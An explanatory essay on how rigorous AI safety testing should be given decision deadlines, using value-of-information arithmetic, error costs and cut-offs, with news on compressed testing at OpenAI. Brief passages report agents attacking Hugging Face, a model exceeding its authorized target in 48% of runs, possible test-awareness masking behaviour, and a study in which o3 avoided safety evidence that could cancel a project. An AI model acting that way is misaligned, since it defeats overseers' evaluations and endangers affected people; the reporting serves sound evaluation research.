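# How rigorous should safety research be when a decision is due? Value of information, error costs and deadlines

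## A decision, a deadline and a standard of evidence

Much AI safety research informs a decision, such as whether to release a model, whether to keep training it, who may use it, or whether to pass a law about it. These decisions have deadlines, and careful research takes time. Decision analysis, which grew out of statistics and operations research, offers a way to work out how reliable an answer has to be when it is needed by a certain date.

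Suppose a company has finished training a model and must choose a release date. Its researchers want to know whether the model would help a person with no security training break into a corporate network. A thorough study would recruit such people, give half of them the model and compare the two groups, which would take months. A few days of automated tests would give a rougher answer. The company can release on schedule with the rough answer, hold the model back until the thorough study ends, or release it with no study at all. Howard Raiffa, one of the founders of decision analysis, included that last option among the choices and called it the "null experiment", meaning acting now without gathering further information, as he explained to Fienberg (2008) in *The Early Statistical Years*.

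In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days (Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 but had days for the newer o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved in the work complained of less thorough tests and too few resources. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to the efficiency of automated testing. Whether days were enough depends on what longer testing would have revealed and what OpenAI would have done differently as a result.

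### Prior, expected loss and the two errors

*The Value of Information in War* (Savage 2023) puts prices on the standard everyday example, an umbrella. There is a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit. That 10% is the prior, the probability someone gives to a claim before running any study of it. The expected loss of a choice is the cost of each thing that can go wrong, multiplied by its probability and added up. Going out without an umbrella has an expected loss of $50 (10% of $500), and an umbrella costs $25, so buying one is the better choice. With the same suit and umbrella but a prior of 4%, the expected loss would be $20 and the umbrella would not be worth its price.

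A forecast can be wrong in two ways. If it predicts a dry day and it rains, that is a miss, a result of "no danger" where there is danger. If it predicts rain and the day stays dry, that is a false alarm. For someone who follows the forecast, a miss costs a suit and a false alarm costs an umbrella, which is a twentieth of the price.

Errors in AI testing also have unequal consequences, though these are seldom measured in money. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the testing firm Pattern Labs, describes two kinds of error. A test that misses a dangerous ability can lead to a release with serious risks. A test that is too strict can put needless limits on a model and keep its benefits from people. It can also lead people to distrust the test and ignore it when a real danger turns up, which has much the same effect as a miss.

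The decision deadline is the moment after which an answer can no longer change a given choice, or can change it only at extra cost. In the suit example, that is the moment of leaving the shop with or without an umbrella. Savage imagines a friend who knows tomorrow's weather for certain. Asking the friend first lowers the expected cost from $25 to $2.50, because there is only a 10% chance of having to buy the umbrella, so the value of the friend's information is $22.50. The day after, the same information would still be true but worth nothing. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the amount by which a signal could reduce expected loss if someone used it optimally. A warning that nobody has the authority to act on therefore has no value, however sound it is.

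The method comes from the statistical decision theory that Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed at Harvard Business School and published in 1961. Raiffa (2002) recounts this history in *Decision Analysis*. Ronald Howard of Stanford independently chose the name decision analysis for similar work. In his 1966 article on the value of information, reprinted in Howard and Matheson (1984), *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, he treats putting a price on uncertainty as the first step in designing an experiment.

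Raiffa's earlier colleagues at Columbia University disliked relying on a prior, because it is often no more than a considered judgment and they thought judgment had no place in a science. Raiffa quotes the statistician Jimmy Savage's reply: "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void." But expert judgment can be overconfident. When Raiffa and Schlaifer asked engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford for ranges that ought to contain the true value half the time, the ranges contained it only about a third of the time. Experts on a new AI model have less of a track record, so their priors probably need a wide margin of error. If a small change in the prior would change the choice, that is a reason to investigate further before choosing.

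### Random error and validity

Rigor is how well a study's design guards against a wrong answer. It has two parts, and more testing time affects them very differently.

Random error comes from chance. If a model can break into a test network in 5% of its attempts, testers who run 20 attempts have a 36% chance of seeing no success, and may well conclude that the model is harmless. With 100 attempts, that chance falls below 1%. More data shrinks random error, and automated tests produce data quickly, so a few days can be enough to reduce it sufficiently.

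A test is valid if it measures the danger in question. Gekker and colleagues work through an example from vulnerability research, the search for unknown security flaws in software. A tester gives the model code with a flaw in it and a hidden piece of text that the model can reach only by exploiting the flaw. If the training data contained that task, the model may write out the solution from memory, which shows that it can use a known flaw but not that it can find a new one. If the tester chooses a flaw that was not in the training data, the model may find a description of it online. Cutting off the internet prevents this but makes the test less like a real attack, since real attackers are online. Running more trials would not fix any of these problems.

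The way a test is set up can change a score substantially. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 3, 2026 announcement of the new model, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle environments that measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. On the benchmark's neutral "Standard" harness (the software that connects a model to the test), the model scored 62.7%, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported. Testing on more puzzles would make both figures more precise but would not close the 37-point gap. The lower score is more useful for comparing developers on equal terms, though someone worried about what the model could do in capable hands may learn more from the higher one.

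A harder validity problem arises when the model can tell that it is being tested. The same announcement describes a new test, prompted by an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Astra may keep to its limits in general, or only when it recognizes a test. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, considers GPT-6 Astra already highly aware of being tested, and quotes OpenAI's finding that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of this. A thousand extra runs would make the 0% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

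People who test models describe both problems. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel of Stanford says that widening a test from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variance to the result. More runs can at least reduce this random error. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, raises the problem of validity when he doubts that results are very informative outside the settings of the test.

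Longer testing sometimes gives more valid results, because some dangers take time to appear. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a paper of November 13, 2026 that tests with a single prompt may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Problems that involve many agents, long tasks or a model's memory are also hard to bring out in a short test. For all these problems, adding machines to a week of testing does not make it equivalent to three months of testing.

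### Three kinds of deadline

The simplest deadline is a fixed date, such as a vote, a hearing or the day a law takes effect. An answer keeps its full value for that decision until the date and has none afterward. The date can also fall earlier than it seems. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that once a system is in use, information about exposure, failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. A team that plans to study a system a year after its release therefore has a deadline on release day, when the record-keeping must already be running.

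In other cases there is no fixed deadline, but the harm from waiting grows each week. The Financial Times's sources said that OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, so by their account each further week of testing meant losing ground to rivals. How much a developer loses by waiting depends on what the wait blocks. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum wait before a developer's staff may use a model for anything but safety tests. The wait would begin when the developer files a fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor, and the minimum would start at 10 days and possibly rise to 90. Training could continue in the meantime. If the rule stopped training as well, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. A wait that binds every developer would also set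 each of them back less, since no rival under the same law could use the time to pull ahead.

Some decisions recur with every new model. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, then abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, then released GPT-6.2 Astra. A study that comes too late for one release may still be in time for the next, which makes a slow study much easier to justify than it would be before a single deadline. But a late finding about an old model is useful only to the extent that the old model resembles the new one. OpenAI had promised special tests for misuse, with custom data and extra training to draw out what a model could do at worst, but the Financial Times reported that it ran them only on older, less capable models. The Decoder noted that it remained unclear how o1 or o3-mini would have done under the same treatment.

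### Who decides, what a mistake costs, and who can undo it

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a decision in terms of who makes it, its purpose, the consequence of an error and how reversible it is. A worked example about a firm called RobotCorp starts with the question of whether to deploy a product, then replaces it with the smaller question of whether to keep paying for safety controls and for the evidence that a later deployment decision would need. The head of product development makes that choice, and can reverse a decision to halt the work. The product is the same, but being right the first time matters much less.

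Three settings differ in these respects. In the first, exploratory research, a researcher or team leader decides which idea to pursue next. A mistake usually wastes some weeks of work and some computing, and the team can return to an idea it dropped. But teams rarely retest an idea they dropped because of a poor experiment, so they tend not to notice the good ideas they missed.

A gate is a point at which training, internal use or release may continue only if the model meets stated conditions. The developer's managers decide, drawing on their own tests and sometimes on outside evaluators. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process to NPR as a cycle of tests and fixes leading up to the release decision. If the tests miss a danger, much of the harm falls on people outside the company, while a false alarm delays the company and loses it sales.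 The managers therefore feel the effects of a false alarm more directly than those of a missed danger. Releasing in stages makes part of the decision reversible. GPT-6 Astra, for example, went to a limited set of organizations before ordinary subscribers. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights or undo a break-in.

When researchers make claims to policymakers, the people who run the study are no longer the ones who decide. Officials seldom see the details of a test and may act on one sentence about it, yet the rule they write can bind a whole industry for years. In late September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies agreed on voluntary steps, including work with an outside auditor or evaluator, while evaluators were telling NPR that their own science was far from sufficient.

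This section tests the claim that the right standard of evidence depends on the decision and not on the study alone. Courts have long worked this way. The same testimony can win damages in a civil suit but fall short of a criminal conviction. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) treats "beyond reasonable doubt" as a claim that the evidence meets a stated bar, rather than as a probability that the defendant committed the crime. Howard's 1966 article also supports the claim, using the example of a firm bidding for a contract. The firm is unsure of its own costs and of its rivals' lowest bid, and the range of possible bids is twice as wide as the range of possible costs. Yet knowing the lowest bid for certain is worth 27 times as much as knowing the costs for certain, because the firm can use the bid to set its price.

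There are two good reasons to doubt the claim. First, a quick test that was good enough for choosing next week's experiment can later be cited in testimony to legislators who have no idea what it was for. Second, a developer in a hurry could use the claim as cover, concluding that its decision needs only the evidence it already has. As a partial remedy for the second problem, Gekker and colleagues want the decision named before anyone builds the test and the threshold for danger agreed at the design stage, when a dispute over it does far less damage than it would once the results are in.

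## Calculating what a study is worth before running it

Before a study starts, nobody knows what it will find, but the people planning it can list the results it might give and ask what they would do after each one. That is enough to estimate its value. The steps are:

1. List the choices, the possible states of the world, and the loss for each combination of the two.
2. Find the choice with the lowest expected loss on present knowledge.
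3. List the results the study could give, with the probability of each.
4. Find the best choice after each result.
5. Average the losses of those choices, weighting each by the probability of its result.

The study is worth the amount by which the loss in step 5 is lower than the loss in step 2.

### An invented release decision

This example is invented and uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. A company has trained a model and can either release it or hold it back. The model is either dangerous or harmless. Based on earlier models, the company's researchers put the prior probability of danger at 20%. Releasing a dangerous model costs 100. Holding back a harmless one costs 10 in lost sales and missed benefits to users. Releasing a harmless model or holding back a dangerous one costs nothing. The unit could be millions of dollars or anything else, as long as it stays the same throughout.

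Gekker and colleagues would also ask whether the decision-maker will rely on the test alone, and whether experts will interpret its output or an automatic rule will turn it into a verdict. In this example, the managers have only the prior and the test result, and they choose the option with the lower expected loss.

If they release the model without a study, the expected loss is 20% of 100, which is 20. If they hold it back, the expected loss is 80% of 10, which is 8. Holding is the better choice, even though the model is 80% likely to be harmless. Any study has to improve on that expected loss of 8.

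### The ceiling on a study's value

Suppose a study could never be wrong. The managers would hold the model if it was dangerous and release it if it was harmless, and they would lose nothing either way. The expected loss would fall from 8 to 0, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 8. To write this as a formula, let L(a, s) be the loss from action a when the true state is s, and let E be the average over the states, weighted by their probabilities:

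EVPI = minₐ E[L(a, s)] − E[minₐ L(a, s)]

The first term is the expected loss of the action that does best on average. The second is the expected loss for someone who learns the state and then picks the best action for it.

Health economists use this method to decide which medical research deserves funding. A task force of ISPOR, a professional society in the field, published two guides to the method in 2020. The second, *Value of Information Analytical Methods* (Rothery, Strong and colleagues, 2020), gives the same formula in terms of benefits, with the highest expected benefit in place of the lowest expected loss.

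The first guide, *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020), contains a small example of how the EVPI can differ from the chance of being wrong. It compares three treatments under five equally likely scenarios. Treatment Y does best on average, with 13 units of health per patient, but another treatment is better in three of the five scenarios, so a health service that chooses Y has a 60% chance of choosing wrongly. Knowing the right scenario in advance would raise the average only from 13 to 15 units, so the EVPI is 2 units per patient. When Y is the wrong choice, it falls short of the best treatment by a little over 3 units on average.

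The EVPI is a useful first check because calculating it requires no details of any study. Fenwick and colleagues recommend stopping the analysis if a study costs more than the EVPI, since even a perfect answer would be worth less than the study costs. In the release example, the company can turn down any study that costs more than 8 without considering its accuracy. A study that costs less than 8 may be worth running, depending on how often it gives the wrong answer.

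### Two imperfect tests

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) measures how much a particular imperfect study is worth. Suppose the company can choose between two tests. The quick test flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. The rigorous test flags 95% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones.

Of 1,000 models like this one, 200 would be dangerous and 800 harmless. The quick test would flag 160 of the dangerous models and 160 of the harmless ones, so a flagged model has a 50% chance of being dangerous. It would clear the other 40 dangerous models and 640 harmless ones, so a cleared model still has a 5.9% chance of being dangerous (40 out of 680).

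If the test flags the model, releasing it has an expected loss of 50 and holding it has an expected loss of 5, so the managers should hold. If the test clears the model, releasing it has an expected loss of 5.9 and holding it 9.4, so they should release. The test flags 32% of the models and clears 68%. The average loss is therefore 32% of 5 plus 68% of 5.9, which comes to 5.6. Without the test the loss was 8, so the EVSI of the quick test is 2.4. As a formula, with x standing for the result of the study:

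EVSI = minₐ E[L(a, s)] − Eₓ[minₐ E[L(a, s) | x]]

The rigorous test flags 190 of the 200 dangerous models and 40 of the 800 harmless ones. A flagged model has an 83% chance of being dangerous, and a cleared one has a 1.3% chance. As before, the best choices are to hold after a flag, with an expected loss of 1.7, and to release after a clear result, with an expected loss of 1.3. The test flags 23% of models and clears 77%, so the average loss is 1.4 and the EVSI is 6.6. That is more than four fifths of what a perfect study would be worth, while the quick test is worth less than a third as much as a perfect study.

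Counting errors gives the same totals. In 1,000 models, the quick test misses 40 dangerous ones, which adds 4.0 to the average loss, and raises 160 false alarms, which add 1.6. False alarms are four times as common as misses but add less than half as much loss in total. A stricter or more lenient pass mark would trade one kind of error for the other and so change the test's value.

When a decision has many uncertain quantities, analysts usually do these steps by simulation. As Rothery and colleagues describe it, the computer draws possible true values from the prior, simulates data the study might produce if those values were correct, updates the prior with those data, and picks the best option. It repeats this thousands of times and averages the outcomes.

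### Net value and the size of a study

The net value of a study is its EVSI minus its cost:

Net value = EVSI − cost of the study in money, staff and delay

In the example, the rigorous test is worth 4.2 more than the quick test, so the company should prefer it only if its extra cost, including any loss from a later answer, is less than 4.2. If the quick test cost 3, its net value would be negative, and the company would do better to hold the model without testing it.

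Fenwick and colleagues advise treating the current evidence as sufficient for the decision if no possible study has a positive net value. In the example, the evidence would be sufficient to hold the model back, because holding is the better choice at the prior of 20%. A company could not use the same argument to release the model unless its prior or its costs were different.

Researchers can also use net value to help decide how large a study should be. Each additional participant improves accuracy by less than the one before, but may cost just as much. In an illustration by Rothery and colleagues, net value is highest at 170 participants, because beyond that the extra reliability is worth less than it costs.

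A study can also inform more than one choice. In the treatment example, the information would help everyone who might receive one of the three treatments. For 100 patients a year over five years, with later benefits counting for slightly less, Fenwick and colleagues calculate a total EVPI of 943 years of healthy life, or about $47 million at $50,000 per year. The result depends heavily on how long the information stays useful. Published studies tend to assume one year and then 10 to 20 years, and Fenwick and colleagues find no clear justification for these periods.

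For AI tests, a sensible period is probably much shorter, because a result about one model may not carry over to the next. A test method may stay useful for longer. If the company could use the quick test on five successive models with the same prior and the same costs, the test would be worth 12 (5 × 2.4). That could justify the cost of building it even if its value for one release could not.

### When a result can change the choice

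At a prior of 20%, the managers would hold the model without a test. They would also hold it if the quick test flagged it, so a flag doesn't change their decision. The test is useful only when it clears the model, which happens in 68% of cases. The managers then release the model, with an expected loss of 5.9 instead of the 9.4 expected from holding it.

The action threshold is the probability of danger at which the better choice changes. The expected loss from releasing the model is 100 times the probability that it is dangerous, and the expected loss from holding it is 10 times the probability that it is harmless. These losses are equal when the probability of danger is one in eleven, or about 9%. The managers should hold the model above that probability and release it below. A study has value only if at least one of its possible results would move the probability across this threshold.

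This is easy to check with odds. The odds of danger are the probability that the model is dangerous divided by the probability that it is harmless, so a prior of 20% gives odds of 0.25. A flag from the quick test multiplies the odds by 4 and a clear result divides them by 4, because the test flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. The odds at the action threshold are 0.1.

- If the prior odds are below 0.025, a probability of about 2.4%, even a flag leaves them below 0.1. The managers would release the model whatever the quick test found.
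- If the prior odds are above 0.4, a probability of about 29%, even a clear result leaves them above 0.1, and the managers would hold the model in every case.

The quick test is therefore worth something only if the prior lies between about 2.4% and 29%. The rigorous test multiplies or divides the odds by 19, so it has value over a much wider range, from about 0.5% to 66%. Here is what each study is worth at several priors, with the costs unchanged:

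| Prior probability of danger | Best choice without a study | EVPI | EVSI, quick test | EVSI, rigorous test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5% | Release | 5.0 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 9.1% | Either | 9.1 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| 20% | Hold | 8.0 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| 40% | Hold | 6.0 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 70% | Hold | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

Both tests are worth most at the action threshold, where the managers have no reason to prefer one choice over the other. If the prior probability of danger is 70%, even the rigorous test is worth nothing. A model that passed it would still have an 11% chance of being dangerous and the managers would not release it, so only a more reliable test could change their decision.

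The calculated value of a study depends on the choices listed in the first step. If the managers could also release the model to a few trusted customers, or fix a problem the test found, some results that wouldn't change the choice between releasing and holding the model could become useful. When a test looks worthless, someone may have left an option off the list.

The values of two tests cannot simply be added. The quick test is worth 2.4 and the rigorous test 6.6, but their sum, 9.0, is more than the 8 that perfect information is worth. Suppose the company runs the rigorous test first, and the two tests make mistakes independently. The probability of danger is then 83% after a flag and 1.3% after a clear result. The quick test cannot change the choice at either probability, so running it as well adds no value. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* similarly distinguishes the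 value of AI advice on its own from its value in combination with what the human user brings. The combined value is usually the relevant one when a system assists a person.

People often skip this check. According to *When do we need more data?* (2015), applied ecologists continually call for more research because they assume that more information leads to better decisions. The paper teaches them to ask whether reducing uncertainty would change a decision. *Why do we continue gathering so much superfluous information*, from the German business school WHU, describes an experiment in which participants could decide based on what they already knew or pay for more information first. They bought too much, even though the experimenters had told them how reliable it was. The paper attributes this to excessive optimism about the quality of the extra information, and found that risk aversion and curiosity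 explained little of it.

### When the inputs are guesses

One objection is that all these inputs are guesses, because nobody can measure the probability that a new model is dangerous before testing it, and the damage from a disaster that has never happened is hard to estimate.

Break-even analysis answers part of this objection by showing how wrong a guess would have to be before the conclusion changed. Here, the quick test has some value for any prior from 2.4% to 29%. Two researchers who put the prior at 5% and 25% disagree by a factor of five, but both should still see some value in the test. If a third says 40%, the disagreement affects whether to run the test, and it is worth finding out why they differ before running it.

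A similar range can be calculated for the losses. With the prior at 20% and a loss of 10 from holding back a harmless model, the quick test has value only if the loss from releasing a dangerous model is between 10 and 160. For the rigorous test, the range is from about 2 to 760. If the loss from releasing a dangerous model were 200 instead of 100, the quick test would be worthless, because even after a clear result, releasing would have an expected loss of 11.8 and holding one of 9.4. The EVPI would still be 8. For very severe dangers, even a clear result from a rough test may not justify a release, and only a highly reliable test is worth running.

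The test's accuracy is also a guess. If the quick test caught less than 68% of dangerous models instead of the assumed 80%, a clear result would no longer justify a release, so the test would have no value at this prior. The true figure could be that low if the test is not valid. Rothery and colleagues recommend building the expected measurement bias into the simulated data. For an AI test, that means estimating how often it would miss a real danger in use, which may be much more often than it missed one in its designers' examples.

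Changing one guess at a time can be misleading. In the example, the quick test keeps some value if either the prior rises to 25% or the cost of a dangerous release rises to 130, but it has none if both happen. Fenwick and colleagues therefore recommend giving every uncertain input a range and varying all the inputs at once. They add that leaving out an input because there is little evidence about it amounts to assuming that its value is known for certain.

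Even if a company refuses to guess the probability that a model is dangerous, its decision implies one. If releasing a dangerous model would be ten times as bad as a needless delay, a company that releases without a study is acting as if that probability were below about 9%. Writing down an estimate lets other people dispute it.

Health economists have a similar difficulty because countries disagree about how much to pay for an extra year of healthy life, so they often show their results over a range of prices. In one illustration from Rothery and colleagues, the EVPI is higher than the cost of the research if a healthy year is worth between $19,000 and $38,000. Someone who is confident that the right price lies in that range can conclude that research may be worthwhile without knowing the exact price.

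Two weaknesses remain. First, the calculation includes only the dangers that someone thought to list, and in effect gives any other danger a probability of zero. Fenwick and colleagues accept that no analysis can include unknown unknowns. Second, the standard formulas assume a risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about the average loss. Some people would accept a higher average loss to avoid a small chance of disaster. They can count a disaster as a larger loss in the calculation, but they must judge how much larger.

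### Why health economists seldom get to use it

Medical decision-makers have had decades to adopt the method, but most have not. Fenwick and colleagues report that studies of it increasingly appear in academic journals, while its use in real decisions remains limited. They explain that people regard the analysis as complex to perform, hard to interpret and slow to compute, and think it leaves out important uncertainties. They add that the methods have not spread widely and that few organizations have staff who can apply them.

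Later work suggests that the task force did not solve the problem. *Implementation Barriers to Value of Information Analysis in Health Technology Decision Making* followed a Dutch decision about which type of breast X-ray to use in cancer screening, and describes the method as "a long way from being standard use". *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies* reviewed published analyses of these treatments and found none that reported the EVSI or the net value. The analyses estimated what better information could be worth but did not compare particular study designs.

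The calculation itself also takes time, which is a bigger obstacle when a decision is urgent. *Making Drug Approval Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* looked back at the emergency approval of COVID-19 drugs and concluded that regulators' approach had delayed approval. But the comparison ignores the time needed to build a working model of the decision and act on its results.

Simpler versions of the calculation can help. Rothery and colleagues describe "minimal modeling", which works directly from a clinical study that already measures the outcomes that matter, without a full model of the disease. They warn that it can oversimplify. In *How can health economics be used in the design and analysis*, an interview study about clinical trials, one participant said formal calculations were rare but rules of thumb based on the same ideas were common.

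The release example suggests that a simple version of this calculation might be practical for AI developers, since it has two choices, two states and two possible results, and takes a few lines of arithmetic. Much of the complexity in medicine comes from modeling a disease over many years. AI researchers would have more trouble than doctors finding credible inputs, but they can at least use the break-even ranges to see which guesses matter.

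A simpler calculation would not remove the organizational obstacles. Fenwick and colleagues note that different people often pay for treatments and for research, and that they need to work closely together for the analysis to have any effect. The same is true when an outside evaluator pays for a test and a developer decides on the release.

### Whether AI models ask for safety evidence

An AI system that makes decisions on someone's behalf may have to choose whether to look for more evidence first. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, tested how four models make this choice: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and o3, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model played a professional deciding whether to deploy a system, such as an emergency triage assistant or a financial fraud detector, and could request evidence about the system's safety before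 deploying it.

A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and halting the project earned nothing. The experiment varied the probability that the evidence would reveal a problem (10%, 40% or 70%), how serious such problems had been in the past, and the points deducted for looking at the evidence (0, 10, 30 or 60). In another condition, requesting the evidence could trigger a mandatory review and get the project cancelled. The evidence ranged from a named report to a pile of old records. Together with five professional settings, this made 900 scenarios, and each model went through every scenario five times.

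When the prompt offered a named report, Claude Opus 4.8 requested it in 96.3% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72.3%, GPT-5.5 in 68.4% and o3 in 48.3%. The seriousness of past problems had a large effect, raising o3's rate from 15% for negligible problems to 89% for the most serious. The probability of finding a problem had much less influence. Increasing it from 10% to 70% raised the rate by 14 points for GPT-5.5, 21 points for Sonnet and 13 points for o3.

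The method in this section gives a rough benchmark for these choices. Suppose that every problem would cause a failure unless the model halted the project, and that a clean report guaranteed success. The report would then be worth 15 points if the probability of a problem were 10%, 60 points at 40%, and 105 points at 70%. At 10%, it would be worth buying for 10 points but not for 30. At 70%, it would be worth buying at any price offered. If the possible problem is a harmless slip in the documentation, however, the report can't improve the decision and is worth nothing at any probability.

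By this benchmark, a higher request rate does not always mean better decisions. Opus requested the report in 85% of the runs where past problems had been negligible, so it must often have requested information that was unlikely to matter. Some of the weak response to probability is also reasonable, since the probability of a problem should make no difference when the problem is harmless. But Tafveez also took cases in which a model had not requested the report and raised the probability to 70%, leaving the rest of the scenario unchanged. With the higher probability, o3 requested the report in only 9% of its cases, GPT-5.5 in 19% and Sonnet in 30%, compared with 66% for Opus.

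Changes in wording could matter more than changes in probability. When Tafveez replaced a vague reference to background records with a reference to a report, between 48% and 80% of selected cases switched from skipping to requesting, although the new wording gave no more information about how likely or serious a problem was. In these cases a model was already close to changing its choice, so the figures show that wording can change a decision but give little indication of how often it would do so in general.

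A separate experiment with 50 scenarios examined why models skip evidence. All four models always looked when there was no penalty or other consequence. When they had to give up 60 points to look, the rate fell to 72% for Opus, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet and 18% for o3. Tafveez then removed the penalty but required the models to fix any problem they found, and warned that this might delay or cancel the project. GPT-5.5 and Opus still always looked, but o3 looked only 40% of the time. When Tafveez kept the requirement but removed the warning about cancellation, o3 looked 86% of the time. The threat to the project therefore deterred o3 more than the work of fixing a problem did.

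The models usually responded well to evidence once they had it. When a finding called for a halt, they halted in 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. They differed mainly in whether they requested the evidence, so a test that provides it would miss much of the difference between them.

The models' explanations were a poor guide to their choices. Most described a comparison of costs and benefits, though Tafveez notes that the coding scheme favored that label. When the probability rose to 70%, Sonnet mentioned the increase in over 90% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. The experiment also made the choice unusually easy to recognize, because the prompt stated the option to look, its price and the chance of finding a problem. In ordinary use, a model would first have to notice that evidence was missing, which the experiment did not test.

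## Setting the pass mark from the costs of the two errors

The quick and rigorous tests in the release example had fixed error rates. Most real tests produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which the test flags the model. A lower cut-off catches more dangerous models but also causes more false alarms.

The right cut-off depends on the action threshold. With M for the cost of a miss and F for the cost of a false alarm, releasing and holding the model have equal expected losses when the probability of danger is

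F / (F + M)

In the example, the threshold is 10/110, the 9% found earlier. The formula depends only on the ratio of the two costs, not on the prior or the accuracy of the test, which helps when nobody can put a price on a disaster. Managers only need to say how many needless delays they would accept to avoid one dangerous release. If they would accept ten, the threshold is 9%, and if they would accept a hundred, it falls to about 1%. If they think the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%.

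### The best cut-off for a score

Suppose the company's test gives each model a score. Harmless models average 0 and dangerous models average 2. Within each group the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of harmless models score between −1 and 1. The groups overlap, so no cut-off separates them perfectly.

The managers should hold a model whenever its score leaves the probability of danger above 9%. To find that score they need its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the score is among dangerous models than among harmless ones. Multiplying the prior odds of danger by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the test. The rule is then to flag the model if

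likelihood ratio × prior odds × (M / F) > 1

The prior odds are 0.25 and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the test should flag any model whose likelihood ratio is above 0.4. For these two bell curves, the likelihood ratio of a score x is e^(2x − 2), which reaches 0.4 at a score of 0.54. Although a score of 0.54 is two and a half times as common among harmless models as among dangerous ones, the managers should still hold any model that scores higher.

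Researchers seldom choose a cut-off this way. The usual convention allows a 5% false-alarm rate, which here puts the cut-off at 1.64. This table compares several cut-offs, assuming that the managers hold every flagged model and release every other:

| Cut-off | Harmless models flagged | Dangerous models missed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 2.5% | 48% | 9.9 |
| 1.64 | 5% | 36% | 7.6 |
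| 1.00 | 16% | 16% | 4.4 |
| 0.54 | 29% | 7% | 3.8 |
| 0.00 | 50% | 2% | 4.5 |

Without a study, the managers would hold the model back, at an expected loss of 8. Testing with the conventional 5% false-alarm rate lowers the loss only to 7.6, while the best cut-off lowers it to 3.8 with the same test. At a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, managers who follow the test have a higher expected loss than if they had not run it. Under the 5% convention, they would release a model that scores just under 1.64, even though it has a 48% chance of being dangerous.

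The 5% convention would be the best choice here if a miss were only about 1.1 times as bad as a false alarm, so a company that uses it is acting as if the two mistakes were about equally bad. The convention does the most harm when data are scarce, as they usually are shortly before a deadline. With four times as many trials per model, random error would halve, and the averages of the two groups would be four standard deviations apart instead of two. The best cut-off would then allow 3.8% false alarms, and the 5% convention would be almost as good.

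Rough estimates of the costs are often good enough. Any cut-off between 0 and 1 keeps the loss within 0.7 of the minimum. The best cut-off also depends on the prior. If the prior were 5% instead of 20%, the best cut-off would be 1.32, with a false-alarm rate of 9%.

Dividing models into dangerous and harmless is a simplification. The statistician Andrew Gelman, discussing a faulty test that led to wrongful convictions, accepts the language of false positives and false negatives where people or things fall into distinct states, but not for scientific hypotheses in general (Gelman, 2016). Skill at breaking into networks is a matter of degree, so a fuller calculation would let the loss from a release grow with the model's skill. If the loss grows steadily and higher scores indicate more skill, there is still one best cut-off, but finding it requires guessing more than two costs and a prior.

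### The same calculation for drug approval

Drug regulators face the same choice, with far better data on the costs. For a new drug, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) typically expects a trial in which a useless drug would have at most a 2.5% chance of appearing to work (the false-positive rate). *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) reports that medicine took this figure from other industries, particularly manufacturing, and calculates what it should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States.

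They measured costs in lost health, not money. For each disease they added the deaths in a year to the years patients lived with disability, weighted by severity, and divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. They used the result, which runs from 0 to 1, as the cost per patient of rejecting a drug that works. It was 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The same formula applied to the harm that medical treatment causes gave 0.07, which they used as the cost per patient of approving a drug that has side effects and no benefit. Wrongly rejecting a drug was therefore ten times as bad as wrongly approving one for pancreatic cancer, but less bad for prostate cancer.

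They also counted the harm from the trial itself. Patients who receive a useless drug suffer its side effects, and every extra participant delays an effective drug for everyone else. Starting from a 50% chance that the drug works, they searched for the trial size and cut-off that minimized the expected harm.

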